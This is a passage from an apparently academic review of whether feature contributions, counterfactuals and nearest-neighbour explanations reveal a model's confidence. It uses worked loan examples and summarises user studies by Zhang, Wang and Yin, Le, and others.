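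Some of the words that lowered confidence were strong evidence for the other answer, such as "great" in a review that RoBERTa classified as negative. Others were negations such as "not" and "no", which were not among the top words supporting either answer.

Chen and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to judge the explanations and collected 900 annotations. In one task, workers saw the words that most supported the prediction and guessed what the model had predicted. In the other, they saw the words with negative contributions and guessed whether deleting them would raise the model's confidence. Workers did better on the negative words in nine of twelve comparisons. For BERT on film reviews, for example, they scored 87% on the negative words and 63% on the supporting ones with one of the methods. The three exceptions were all on the senators' tweets. Of the workers, 71% said they wanted to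 see the negative words as well as the supporting ones.

These scores are weak evidence that people understand uncertainty better than predictions. The two tasks were different, and because the experimenters had picked words that lowered the model's confidence, a worker who always answered "yes" would probably have scored very well. The workers also saw the model's probability in the second task, so they didn't have to infer its confidence. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) introduced a related test, in which people see the model's probability and the strongest evidence for and against a low-confidence classification, then guess the true category without reading the text. Both tests measure what people can do with opposing evidence once they know how confident the model is.

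The three income predictions show a further limit of the proposal. The shop manager's prediction has no negative contributions, yet the model's confidence is barely above 50% because the positive contributions only just overcome the low base value. The engineer's prediction has a negative contribution but much higher confidence. Negative contributions can therefore explain doubt that comes from conflicting evidence, but not doubt that comes from weak evidence. A user who takes the lack of negative bars as a sign of confidence will trust the shop manager's prediction too much.

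### Uncertainty about the contributions themselves

A confident prediction can have very uncertain contributions. Suppose income and rent rise and fall together so closely that the data cannot show which of them matters for repaying a loan. One good model might give income +3.0 and rent +1.0, and another might swap those values. With a base value of −1.0, both models predict a 95% chance that the applicant will repay. Conversely, data on a million people might fix the shop manager's contributions at almost exactly +0.7 and +0.4 and still leave his prediction at 52%.

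Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, developed ways to put intervals around feature contributions. They used simulated data, so they knew the true contributions. The data had three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. An obvious approach, training many models and taking the range of their explanations, produced intervals that contained the true value only 51% of the time, against a target of 95%. A Bayesian method, which draws many plausible models given the data and takes the middle 95% of their contributions, reached the target with intervals almost four times as wide. However, it depends on reasonable starting assumptions about the model, and its coverage fell to 75% when those assumptions were wrong.

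These intervals concern the best possible model of the data, which is what a scientist studying incomes would want to understand. A loan officer uses one particular model, but its feature contributions can be unstable too. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same model and the same cases with different random samples of background data. For one applicant whom a model confidently rejected, the three leading features in one run were loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. On a larger credit dataset, the most important feature differed between two runs for the same neural network in 43% of comparisons.

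Unstable contributions are an unreliable sign of a doubtful prediction. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations of the uncertain predictions were generally less stable, but many explanations of confident ones also changed a lot, and on the larger credit dataset the pattern reversed for several types of model. They suggest that when several contributions are small and close together, slight fluctuations are enough to change their order. A user who sees only one run cannot notice the instability. A designer can draw an uncertainty bar around each contribution, but a wide bar does not mean that the model is unsure of its prediction.

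### Cases unlike the training data

Contributions also fail to reveal that a case is unlike anything the model has learned from. Lundberg and Lee's formula for a linear model with independent features shows why:

contribution = weight × (value − average value)

The further a value lies from the average, the larger its contribution, whether or not the training data contained similar values. Suppose the bank's model has a base value of 1.4 and adds 0.1 to the log-odds for every 1,000 of monthly income above an average of 3,500. The self-employed diver from earlier, who earns his whole year's income in two months, reports 18,500 for last month, but nobody in the training data earned more than 9,000 a month. His income contributes +1.5, so if nothing else in his file matters, the log-odds are 2.9 and the confidence is 95%. The officer sees a long bar in favour of repayment, which would look the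 same if it were based on thousands of similar borrowers.

More flexible models have a different problem, but it is no easier to see. Marx and colleagues point out that such a model could drastically change its prediction for a rare input without changing any of its other predictions on the dataset. The data therefore barely constrain that prediction, but a single trained model still gives one definite value, which SHAP divides into definite contributions. Short bars don't indicate an unfamiliar case either. In the linear formula, a feature contributes nothing when its value is exactly average, and the model often has the most data on average people.

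*Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. If a classifier knows dogs and wolves, a picture of a husky should produce high confusion between the two, while a picture of something from neither class should produce high ignorance. A chart of feature contributions to "dog" can show evidence for and against that class, as it might for the husky, but it has no bar to show that an image is unlike anything in the training data.

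Researchers who want such a warning therefore compute a separate quantity. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* derives its uncertainty score from reconstruction error, the difference between a patient's actual data and a reconstruction of it. The errors for individual features explain the score, so a doctor could see which value was unusual. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) divides uncertainty among the pixels of an image, with one map for aleatoric uncertainty and another for epistemic uncertainty.

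Del Prete, Mashaallah and Amato (2026), in *Uncertainty and Explainability for Equitable Recidivism Prediction*, calculated both feature contributions and uncertainty for predictions on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they ran a neural network 200 times for each defendant, with random parts of it switched off, and measured how much the predicted risk of reoffending varied. By this measure, about 29% of Black defendants had highly uncertain predictions, compared with 20% of white defendants, and predictions for younger people were also less certain. According to the SHAP contributions, age and prior offences were the main influences on the predicted risk. These contributions could not have shown the differences in uncertainty between groups, because they add up to a single output and the uncertainty is the spread across all 200.

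## What counterfactuals and similar cases reveal about confidence

A counterfactual explanation has no contributions to add up, but the size of the change it describes might indicate the model's confidence. If debts only 2,000 higher would have made the model predict default, a loan officer might infer that the model has low confidence in its prediction. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) applies this reasoning in a tool that lets doctors edit a recorded heartbeat and see how the model's output changes. If a slight edit changes the output drastically, the doctor has a reason not to rely on the prediction.

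The reasoning is sound for a simple model, as long as every counterfactual changes the same feature. But counterfactuals often change different features for different people, and an uncertain prediction can then come with a larger change than a confident one.

### The distance to the decision boundary

A linear model such as logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, so that its log-odds are w·x + b. The decision boundary is where the log-odds are 0 and the model switches from one answer to the other. The shortest distance from a case to the boundary is

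distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The top of the fraction is the log-odds without their sign, so

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−‖w‖ × distance))

Since ‖w‖ is the same for every case, a prediction further from the boundary always has higher confidence. Anyone who knew the distances for two applicants could tell which prediction was less confident.

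The idea is older than most current explanation methods. The 2023 survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* cites a 1995 paper in which Dasarathy proposed using the "nearest unlike neighbour" to help estimate confidence in a decision. This neighbour is the most similar past case with a different outcome.

But counterfactuals rarely show this shortest distance. Suppose a loan model uses only savings and yearly income, both in thousands, with weights of 0.8 and 0.1 and a constant of −5.4. It predicts that both of these applicants will repay.

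| | Savings | Income | Log-odds | Confidence | Fall in savings that reaches the boundary | Fall in income that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 2,000 | 42,000 | 0.4 | 60% | 500 | 4,000 |
| Teacher | 4,000 | 42,000 | 2.0 | 88% | 2,500 | 20,000 |

If both counterfactuals change savings or both change income, the teacher's change is five times the nurse's, and the officer can see which prediction is more confident. But suppose the officer reads that the nurse's prediction would flip if her income fell from 42,000 to 38,000, and the teacher's if his savings fell from 4,000 to 1,500. The nurse's change is now 4,000 and the teacher's is 2,500, so the nurse's is larger even though her prediction is less confident.

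To correct for this, the officer would have to multiply each change by its feature's weight, which a counterfactual does not show. For the nurse, 4 × 0.1 gives log-odds of 0.4, and for the teacher, 2.5 × 0.8 gives 2.0. The order is wrong because savings have eight times the weight of income, while the teacher's log-odds are only five times the nurse's.

### Units and scaling

The officer could compare percentages instead. The nurse's income has to fall by about 10% to flip her prediction, and the teacher's savings have to fall by 63% to flip his, so percentages rank the two predictions correctly. But they fail for other pairs. An electrician with savings of 1,000 and an income of 50,000 has log-odds of 0.4, like the nurse, and his prediction flips if his savings fall by 50%. The teacher's prediction flips if his income falls by 48%, so his and the electrician's predictions look about equally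 safe.

A more common remedy is to measure each change against how much the feature varies in the data. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the median distance of its values from their median. If this is 10,000 for income and 1,000 for savings, the nurse's change becomes 0.4 and the teacher's 2.5, which is the right order. If the deviation for savings is 8,000 instead, the teacher's change becomes 0.3 and the order is wrong again. Scaling removes the effect of the arbitrary choice of units, but it doesn't make the features equally influential. Le and colleagues' software uses the scaled distances to search for a counterfactual, but the table it shows users gives the original values.

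Some changes have no obvious size. One of Le and colleagues' examples changes a person's occupation from "service" to "manager", and nothing on the screen shows whether that is a bigger change than working ten more hours a week.

### Constraints and changes to several features

If software could change any feature in a linear model freely and always chose the smallest total change, it would change the same feature every time, the one that moves the log-odds most per unit of change. The sizes of the changes would then rank the predictions correctly by confidence. Designers have good reasons to restrict which changes are allowed. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, note that it is of little use to tell an applicant that the bank would have approved the loan had their age been −10. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, explained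 predicted house prices with counterfactuals that could not alter the postcode, energy efficiency or monument status, reduce the living area below 30 square metres, or set the year of construction later than 2024.

Sensible rules like these can cause the reversal in the loan example. A baker with no savings and an income of 58,000 has the same log-odds as the nurse, 0.4. Because savings cannot fall below zero, the software has to change her income instead, by 4,000. It can still change the teacher's savings, and does so by 2,500.

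When a counterfactual changes several features, the officer also has to decide how to combine the changes. The nurse's prediction also flips if her savings fall by 300 and her income by 1,600. The total change is 1,900 if he adds the two amounts and about 1,630 if he uses straight-line distance, compared with 500 for savings alone. He might instead count the changed features and conclude that it takes more to overturn the nurse's prediction than the teacher's.

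Constraints can only lengthen the route to the boundary, so a small change is better evidence about confidence than a large one. In this model, if a straight-line change of 500 flips the prediction, the confidence is at most 60%. If a change of 4,000 flips it, the confidence could be anything up to 96%. A user can therefore treat a small change in a heavily weighted feature as a warning, but should not treat a large change as reassurance.

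### Models that are not linear

In a non-linear model, even the shortest distance to the boundary may not match the confidence. Suppose a decision tree splits borrowers at an income of 40,000, and 95% of those above that repaid but only 30% of those below it. An applicant who earns 40,100 and another who earns 90,000 both get "will repay" with 95% confidence. The first prediction flips if the applicant's income falls by more than 100, and the second only if it falls by more than 50,000.

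The officer might still be right to worry more about the applicant on 40,100. The tree gives everyone above the line the same score, but distance from a boundary can contain information about mistakes that a model's usual score lacks. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that images a network misclassified lay much closer to its boundary than those it classified correctly. *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (Mandelbaum, 2017) found that a score computed from the network's internal representation of the data predicted errors better than common confidence scores. These results support using distance to detect likely errors, but an officer who did so would not be reading the model's own confidence.

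In a deep network, a counterfactual may also fail to show the shortest distance to the decision boundary. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) explains that the boundary is too complicated to compute this distance directly. A changed image that gets a different answer provides only an upper bound, since a smaller change in another direction might also have worked. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* adds that after ordinary training the boundary lies close to most natural images, which is why tiny changes can fool these networks. If nearly every prediction flips after a change too small to see, a flip alone doesn't indicate that the model was uncertain.

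The linear argument still works in a deep network's feature space, the set of numbers that the network computes from the input before its final step, because the boundary between two answers is flat there. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) proves upper and lower bounds on confidence from the distance to the nearest boundary in that space. But a counterfactual shows a change to the input, and a small change to the input can cause a large change in the feature space.

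Magnitude can be most misleading for unfamiliar cases. The self-employed diver, who earned 18,500 in one month, had log-odds of 2.9, with each 1,000 of income contributing 0.1. His monthly income would have to fall by 29,000 to flip the prediction, which is more than he earned, so no possible fall in income would flip it. An officer who takes a large magnitude as a sign of safety would therefore feel most secure about an applicant unlike anyone in the training data.

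### Similar cases with different outcomes

Users can judge uncertainty from a nearest-neighbour explanation by how much the neighbours' outcomes differ. If all five similar borrowers repaid, the prediction looks safe, and if two defaulted, it looks doubtful. When the model predicts by a vote among the neighbours, the winning answer's share of the vote can serve as the confidence score, so users can work out the exact score from an explanation that shows all the voters. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the mix of outcomes gives an idea of how reliable a prediction is, provided the similarity measure is meaningful. It adds that when another type of model makes the prediction, the neighbours act as a surrogate for it. The neighbours might all have repaid even though the model is only 60% confident, for example because the software matched them on age,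 which the model hardly uses.

A small number of neighbours also gives a noisy reading. Suppose each of the nurse's neighbours independently has a 60% chance of repaying, and each of the teacher's has an 88% chance. With five neighbours each, the nurse's group would contain at least as many repaid loans as the teacher's about 24% of the time. With fifty each, this would happen less than 1% of the time, but few loan officers would read fifty files.

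Some designs remove the cue by showing only examples from the predicted class. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability* describes these as "normative" explanations. If the software picks five borrowers because they repaid, a loan officer can't tell from them how uncertain the model is.

The tool in that paper shows how much a fuller display can convey. It classifies heartbeats into four types. For each new beat, it finds the 50 training examples closest to it in the network's final hidden layer and shows a bar chart of their types. Forty-five normal neighbours out of fifty suggest a safer prediction than twenty-five do. The tool also lists the neighbours in order of similarity, which matters if, say, the ten that disagree are the ten closest. It also draws their waveforms on top of each other. If the lines scatter or look unlike the new beat, the training data may contain few cases like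 it. Neither feature contributions nor an ordinary counterfactual gives that warning. The loan officer could get a similar warning about the diver if he saw that all the "similar" borrowers had ordinary monthly salaries, but not if the screen showed only that five out of five had repaid.

Disagreement between neighbours can also indicate noise in the data. Some heartbeats in the training set looked almost identical but had different labels, presumably because the doctors who labelled them had also seen the surrounding beats, which were not part of the network's input.

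Eleven physicians and three medical students tried the tool. When it showed the neighbours, they agreed with 48% of the model's wrong predictions and 70% of its correct ones. With a comparison display, which highlighted the important parts of the heartbeat and gave the model's probability, they agreed with 73% of wrong predictions and 64% of correct ones. Participants using the comparison display often convinced themselves that a wrong prediction was right by looking for features that would justify it.

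This is encouraging evidence for showing neighbours, especially since the comparison display included a confidence score. But each person saw only four wrong predictions per display, the results varied widely between people, and "not sure" counted as not agreeing. The experiment compared right predictions with wrong ones, rather than high-confidence predictions with low-confidence ones. The bar chart also effectively showed the confidence, because it displayed the neighbours' votes, and in this version of the tool the majority vote was the prediction.

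### Counterfactuals for the uncertainty itself

Antorán and colleagues look for the smallest plausible change to the input that would make the model certain, rather than one that would flip its answer. Their method, CLUE, works with Bayesian neural networks, which can represent epistemic uncertainty because they keep a range of plausible settings for their parameters instead of a single one.

CLUE relies on a second network, trained to compress each case into a few numbers and rebuild a realistic case from them. The method adjusts those numbers step by step to minimise the sum of two quantities:

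uncertainty about the rebuilt case + distance between the rebuilt case and the original

Searching among the compressed numbers keeps the result realistic. When Antorán and colleagues changed a handwritten digit's pixels directly to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible, the result looked like noise, yet the model was certain about it. CLUE instead produced a plausible digit with its lower part corrected. For a case unlike the training data, CLUE returns the nearest familiar case. For the diver, that might be a borrower with a steady salary, which could show the officer that the diver's income was unlike those in the training data.

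Even here, the magnitude depends on more than the model's uncertainty. When the second network was too small to reproduce the original images well, the counterfactuals included unnecessary changes that increased their distance from the originals, although the model's uncertainty about the originals had not changed. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends CLUE to produce a set of counterfactuals for one case, which gives a user several magnitudes to interpret instead of one.

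Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on graduate students in machine learning, ten for each of four versions of a survey. In each of 18 questions, participants saw a case the model was uncertain about and a similar one it was certain about, then judged whether it would be certain about a third. They answered 82% correctly when CLUE had generated the certain case, 62% when other people had picked it, 62% when it was random, and 53% when it came from the direct method that had turned the digit into noise. A good contrast helped people learn what makes the model uncertain. But the survey labelled the first two cases "uncertain" and "certain", so nobody had to infer the model's confidence from the size of the change.

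Antorán and colleagues also propose showing feature importance when the model is confident and a CLUE when it is not. A user of such a system would know from the type of explanation alone which predictions were uncertain.

### Le and colleagues' experiment

Le and colleagues also made counterfactuals about confidence, but designed them for ordinary users. They explain, for example, why the model is 70% confident that an employee will leave, and not 40% or less. The software looks for a similar case where the prediction is the same but the confidence is past the chosen threshold. Their confidence score is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers, so an even split scores 0%, and a score of 57.8% means the predicted answer has a probability of about 79%.

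They presented these counterfactuals in two ways. The example-based version was a table that listed the original case beside altered ones. For instance, the model predicted that a 63-year-old service worker earned less than $50,000, with a confidence score of 57.8%. The prediction would have been the same if he were a manager or worked in a skilled specialty, but the score would have dropped to 30.1% or 42.1%, respectively. The visual version graphed the confidence score for every value of one feature, which makes the highest point and the trend easier to see but cannot show several features changing together.

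The experiment had 180 participants from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half worked with predictions about income and half with predictions about which employees would leave a company, both from logistic regression models with seven features. Within each half, 30 people saw no explanation, 30 saw the tables and 30 saw the graphs. Each person answered ten questions, picking which of three cases the model would be most confident about. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored 0, so guessing lost an average of one point per question.

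Tables and graphs both improved the scores. Le and colleagues' preprint reports the effect on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation between the groups). The effect was 0.41 with tables and 0.62 with graphs in the income task, and 0.85 and 0.87 in the task about employees leaving. The difference between tables and graphs was not significant in either task. Participants who saw explanations also reported more trust in the model. Trust and satisfaction were higher with graphs than with tables, but only in the income task.

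Participants explained each choice in writing, and Le and colleagues analysed 1,112 of these comments from the two explanation groups. When the cases differed in a category such as occupation, about nine in ten correct answers or more came from matching the cases to the examples, without mention of any trend. With numerical features, nearly all the correct answers did mention a trend. The mistakes were varied:

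- When a category appeared as a number, such as job level, many assumed that confidence rose steadily with it. This accounted for 39 of 41 errors on categories with tables in the employee task, and 21 of 27 with graphs.
- Some read a trend backwards, which accounted for 23 of 24 errors on numerical features with tables in the income task.
- Some would not extend a trend past the end of the graph, or apply an example about a sales representative to a laboratory technician.
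- One participant had to choose between daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247. Lower pay made the model more confident that someone would leave, but the participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400, a rate in the example.

The experiment shows that people can learn how confidence depends on the features when they see the scores for several versions of a case. It doesn't show that they can infer confidence from counterfactual magnitude, because both kinds of explanation included the confidence score. A participant who had seen scores for three occupations could often rank three new people by occupation without considering how large any change was. The control group saw no scores, so the benefit could have come from the scores, the counterfactuals or both. Separating these effects would require a group that sees ordinary counterfactuals without scores, as some of Wang and Yin's participants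 did. Some people misread the direction of a trend even with the numbers in front of them, which suggests that magnitude would be hard to use.

### What users take from ordinary counterfactuals

Röber and colleagues compared ordinary single-point counterfactuals, which give one altered case, with interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values for each feature. Their 236 participants estimated Dutch house prices with help from a model and saw either no explanation, SHAP scores, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Each counterfactual showed what would have lowered the predicted price by 50,000.

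In the first 20 trials, participants saw the prediction and the explanation before giving their own estimate. Only the interval group's estimates were significantly more accurate than the control group's. The single-point group's advantage over the control group was not quite significant (p = 0.079), and the explanation groups did not differ significantly from one another, so the evidence that intervals are better than single points is weak. In the next 20 trials, participants tried to guess the model's prediction from the house's features, and no group did significantly better than another. In the last 30, they chose whether to leave the estimate to the model or make it themselves. The interval group chose the model more often than the control group did, but not in the half of the trials where three of the ten features were hidden.

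These results show how much people rely on a model overall, not whether they can tell its confident predictions from its doubtful ones. When participants chose between the model and themselves, they saw only the house's features, without an explanation of that prediction. The size of the change in these counterfactuals also could not have revealed the model's confidence. A price has no decision boundary, and the target was always 50,000 below the prediction, so the size of the change depended on how sensitive the predicted price was to each feature. If 20 square metres were worth 50,000 in both a common type of house and a very unusual one, the two counterfactuals could look the same even if the model's estimate for the unusual house was far less certain.

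Users may also draw conclusions that a counterfactual does not support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four types of explanation of a model that predicts disease risk. The counterfactual gave values of glucose and body mass index that would have changed a person's prediction from high risk to low. Participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One was about the effect of such a change, which they could infer from the explanation. The other was about how important the two features were, which they could not.

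Only 53% judged the first statement correctly, and only 39% recognised that the second was impossible to infer. Random guessing would have given 33%. People over-interpreted the other three types of explanation even more. Those who wrongly thought they could infer the answer were more confident than those who saw that they could not.

Xuan and colleagues did not ask about the model's confidence, but mistakes about how much each feature matters would make the size of a counterfactual change harder to interpret. An officer who reads that the nurse's prediction would flip at an income of 38,000 may conclude that income matters most to the model, when 1,000 in savings counts for eight times as much as 1,000 in income. He would then mistake the 4,000 gap in income for a comfortable margin, although the model is only 60% confident that she will repay.

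## Experiments that show explanations without confidence scores

Zhang and colleagues put people in much the same position as the hypothetical loan officer who mistakes a 4,000 gap in income for a comfortable margin. Their participants saw a model's prediction and an explanation of it, but no confidence score. Other participants had already done the same task with the score and no explanation, so the effects of the two can be compared.

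### An income task with displayed scores

Zhang and colleagues asked people to predict whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The first experiment had 72 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and weekly hours. Each fact had a number from 0 to 10 beside it, showing how many in ten people with that value earned more than $50,000. One man's managerial job had a 5, and his 40-hour week had a 2. These numbers gave participants some of an expert's background knowledge, but participants still had to combine all eight into one judgement.

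After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, eight from each of the five confidence bands. They made their own prediction, saw some information from the model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. They earned 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 for a wrong one. They had to wait ten seconds before submitting, which discouraged hasty clicking.

The experiment varied three things, each for half the participants, which made eight groups of nine. Half saw the model's confidence score. Half saw the model's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without seeing it. Half worked with a model that did not use marital status, the most important of the eight facts, and knew that they had a fact the model lacked.

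When the model's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw confidence scores switched to its answer clearly more often than those who didn't. Between 50% and 80%, the two groups switched at similar rates, though below 60% the scores seem to have discouraged some people from switching. The effect of seeing scores depended significantly on the model's level of confidence (F = 15.8, p < .001). F compares the variation an effect accounts for with the variation left over, so chance alone would give a value near 1. Among the 36 participants without scores, the level of confidence had no significant effect on switching (F = 1.84, p = .126).

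The same interaction was significant but much weaker for final agreement (F = 3.82, p = .005). These F values imply that, after excluding variation due to other effects, the interaction accounted for about 20% of the remaining variation in switching and about 6% in agreement. Some weakening is expected because the agreement measure includes cases where the user and the model agreed by coincidence.

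Confidence scores also increased switching on average (F = 4.64, p = .035), so participants relied on the model more overall, and especially when its confidence was high. The scores guided reliance about equally well when participants could not see the model's answer, and they were still willing to let the model decide a case if its confidence was high.

### Why accuracy did not rise

Participants alone were right 65% of the time, and the model alone 75%. The average bonus of $1.16 suggests that about 70% of final answers were correct, if the bonus covered only the 40 main cases. Showing confidence scores did not significantly change the accuracy of final answers.

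A simple formula helps to explain why. If people are equally likely to switch whether the model is right or wrong, then

final accuracy = own accuracy + s × (model accuracy − own accuracy)

where s is the share of disagreements in which they switch. With s at 50%, the result is 65 + 0.5 × 10, or 70%. The same formula applies within each band of confidence, so extra switching helps only as much as the model's lead over the person in that band allows.

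Zhang and colleagues found that the model was more accurate than participants in every confidence band, though the gap was smaller when its confidence was low. Someone relying only on the confidence score would therefore have done best to follow the model every time, which would have given 75% accuracy. Participants who rejected its low-confidence predictions were replacing an answer that had perhaps a 55% chance of being right with one of their own that was no more likely to be right.

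There was little to gain on the confident predictions either. Suppose that above 80% confidence the model was right 90% of the time and participants 75%. If the scores raised the rate of switching on these predictions from 50% to 80%, accuracy on them would rise by 4.5 points. They made up two fifths of the total, so overall accuracy would rise by only 1.8 points. With 36 people on each side of the comparison, the margin of error was over 3 points even if every decision was independent, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of this size.

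Zhang and colleagues explain their result by where people and the model each make mistakes, which they call each side's error boundary. People already agreed with most of the model's confident predictions. On the uncertain ones, people's own judgments were no better, because the cases were hard for them too. Showing confidence might improve decisions more when a person has information the model lacks.

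The researchers tried to create such a situation by withholding marital status from the model, but participants who had this extra fact got no clear benefit. The model's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83% without marital status, so the other seven facts must have contained most of the same information. A loan officer who has met the applicant may know something that is much harder to infer from the file.

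### Explanations in place of scores

In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed nine new people SHAP contributions instead of confidence scores. They compared this group with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen only the model's prediction and one that had also seen its confidence.

The chart had a bar for each of the eight facts and another for the base value, so it showed every contribution that determines the model's confidence. Participants could have worked out the prediction from it by checking whether the orange or the blue bars were longer in total. For that reason, the second experiment had no version in which people handed cases to the model without seeing its prediction.

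Participants who saw explanations switched at about the same rate in all five confidence bands, as did those who saw only the prediction. The interaction between group and confidence level was significant (F = 3.81, p < .001). On average, the group with scores switched more often than the group with explanations (p < .001) and the group with only the prediction (p = .011). The explanation and prediction-only groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = .66). Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups (F = 0.81, p = .457) and was, if anything, lower with explanations.

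Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons. People without training in machine learning may not have thought of adding up the bars, and may instead have checked whether the most important reasons were sensible. In two low-confidence examples from the experiment, the main reason for predicting a high income was marital status. That reason is sensible and would also appear beside many confident predictions, so a user who checked only the main reason would notice nothing wrong. Other participants may have found the chart overwhelming or ignored it. The explanation method may also not have reflected the model's certainty faithfully, although the sums are exact if the software computes SHAP values exactly.

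They contrast their result with a well-known demonstration in which explanations revealed that an image classifier treated snow in the picture as the sign of a wolf rather than a husky. That flaw affected the whole model, and a person could see from the explanation that snow was a bad reason. The income model had no such obvious flaw. Its uncertain predictions could rest on the same good reasons as its confident ones, but with more evidence on the other side.

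### What nine people can show

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that explanations support trust calibration and rejected that hypothesis, but their statistics support a narrower conclusion. The interaction across the three groups would be significant even if only the scores had changed anybody's behaviour. The pairwise comparisons tested average rates of switching, which correspond to b₁ in the earlier regression, whereas the evidence on hidden confidence is b₃. They did not separately test whether explanations changed the gap compared with the prediction alone, so that part of their conclusion depends on how flat the results look on a graph in which each set of points comes from nine people.

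A rough calculation shows that such a graph could hide a real effect. Participants in the second experiment were right 63% of the time before they saw the model's answer. If their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, each would have disagreed with it on about 17 of the 40 cases, for a group total of about 157. Perhaps 70 of these disagreements would be in the two lowest confidence bands and 50 in the two highest. If participants switched to the model's answer about half the time, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 26 points. If explanations had widened the gap by 20 points, a test would have missed it about two times out of three.

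The results for final agreement support the same conclusion. The three groups did not differ significantly (F = 0.64, p = .537), although people with scores appeared to agree more often when the model's confidence was above 70%. If nine people per group were too few to establish that difference, they were also too few to rule out a smaller effect of explanations.

The design also made it harder for explanations to help. Every participant saw the numbers from 0 to 10, so even the group without explanations had a rough idea of how each fact related to income. The bars therefore added less than they would have to a loan application without such numbers. The explanation group also came from a separate round of recruitment, so differences between the people in each round could have hidden or exaggerated an effect.

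### Four explanations and two tasks

Wang and Yin tested explanations on much larger groups. In one task, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 predicted whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. Each task had a control group that saw only the model's predictions and four groups that also saw one type of explanation: feature importance, feature contributions, nearest neighbours or a counterfactual. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 156 people in the first task and 112 in the second.

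Each participant judged 32 cases, some where the model's confidence was high and some where it was low. For each case, they gave an initial answer, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and gave a final answer. At the end, they answered questions that tested their understanding of the model and rated how well they thought they understood it.

This design can separate the three properties that Wang and Yin expect of a good explanation. The questions at the end measure understanding. Comparing behaviour on high-confidence and low-confidence cases can show uncertainty awareness. For trust calibration, they distinguish appropriate trust from overtrust, which usually means following a wrong prediction, and undertrust, which usually means rejecting a right one. A participant who catches more of the model's mistakes would therefore improve on trust calibration, even if he cannot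 tell a prediction made with 95% confidence from one made with 58%.

Feature importance is a useful comparison because it does not contain the confidence in any particular prediction but could still help people infer it. Someone who has learned that the model relies mostly on prior offences and age might expect low confidence for a 60-year-old with a long record, because the two features push the prediction in opposite directions. If feature importance helped as much as feature contributions, it would probably be because people were learning how the model works rather than reading confidence off the contribution bars.

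The groups were large enough for a negative result to be informative. If half the cases were high-confidence, groups of 156 would reliably detect a change of about 5 points in the agreement gap, and groups of 112 a change of about 6. These figures come from the same calculation that gave 36 people per group for a ten-point change.

Wang and Yin extended the work in *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), which covers three experiments and adds a more complex type of model. Many of the explanations had none of the three desirable properties on tasks where people knew little about the subject, but feature contributions had more of them when people knew more, including with the complex model.

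With a linear model, an extra prior offence always moves the log-odds by the same amount, so a user can learn from a few charts how much each fact counts and apply that to later cases. With a complex model, the same offence might count heavily against a young defendant and hardly at all against an older one. If feature contributions had helped only because people memorised a few constant weights, the advantage should have disappeared with the complex model.

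The repetition also makes it less likely that the original finding was a fluke. Testing four explanations for three properties in two tasks requires at least 24 comparisons with the control group. If no explanation had any effect, about one of those comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level.

Feature contributions had an advantage across three properties taken together, but two of these, understanding and trust calibration, do not require the user to know how confident the model is. The bars show which facts affected a prediction, so it would be unsurprising if they improved understanding. They could also improve trust calibration by letting knowledgeable people spot bad reasons. The result makes feature contributions the most promising of the four explanations for revealing confidence, but it does not by itself show that people read confidence from them.

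### Why familiarity might matter

Wang and Yin chose the two tasks because people know more about one than the other. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they had more prior knowledge of the recidivism task.

If users worked out confidence by adding up the contributions, familiarity with the subject should have made little difference. Adding a bar of +1.2 for a defendant's age to one of −0.9 for his clean record takes the same arithmetic as adding +1.2 for an area's elevation to −0.9 for its soil, and requires no knowledge of crime or trees. Yet familiarity seems to matter a lot, which suggests that people were doing something else with the explanations, such as comparing the model's reasons with their own beliefs.

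If a model predicts that a 45-year-old man with no previous offences will reoffend, mainly because of where he lives, most people would have an opinion about that reason, and many would reject the prediction. If a model predicts that an area is covered in spruce, mainly because it lies at 2,900 metres, few people would know whether to object. Familiarity with the subject could help users reject predictions with implausible reasons, whether the model's confidence was 60% or 95%.

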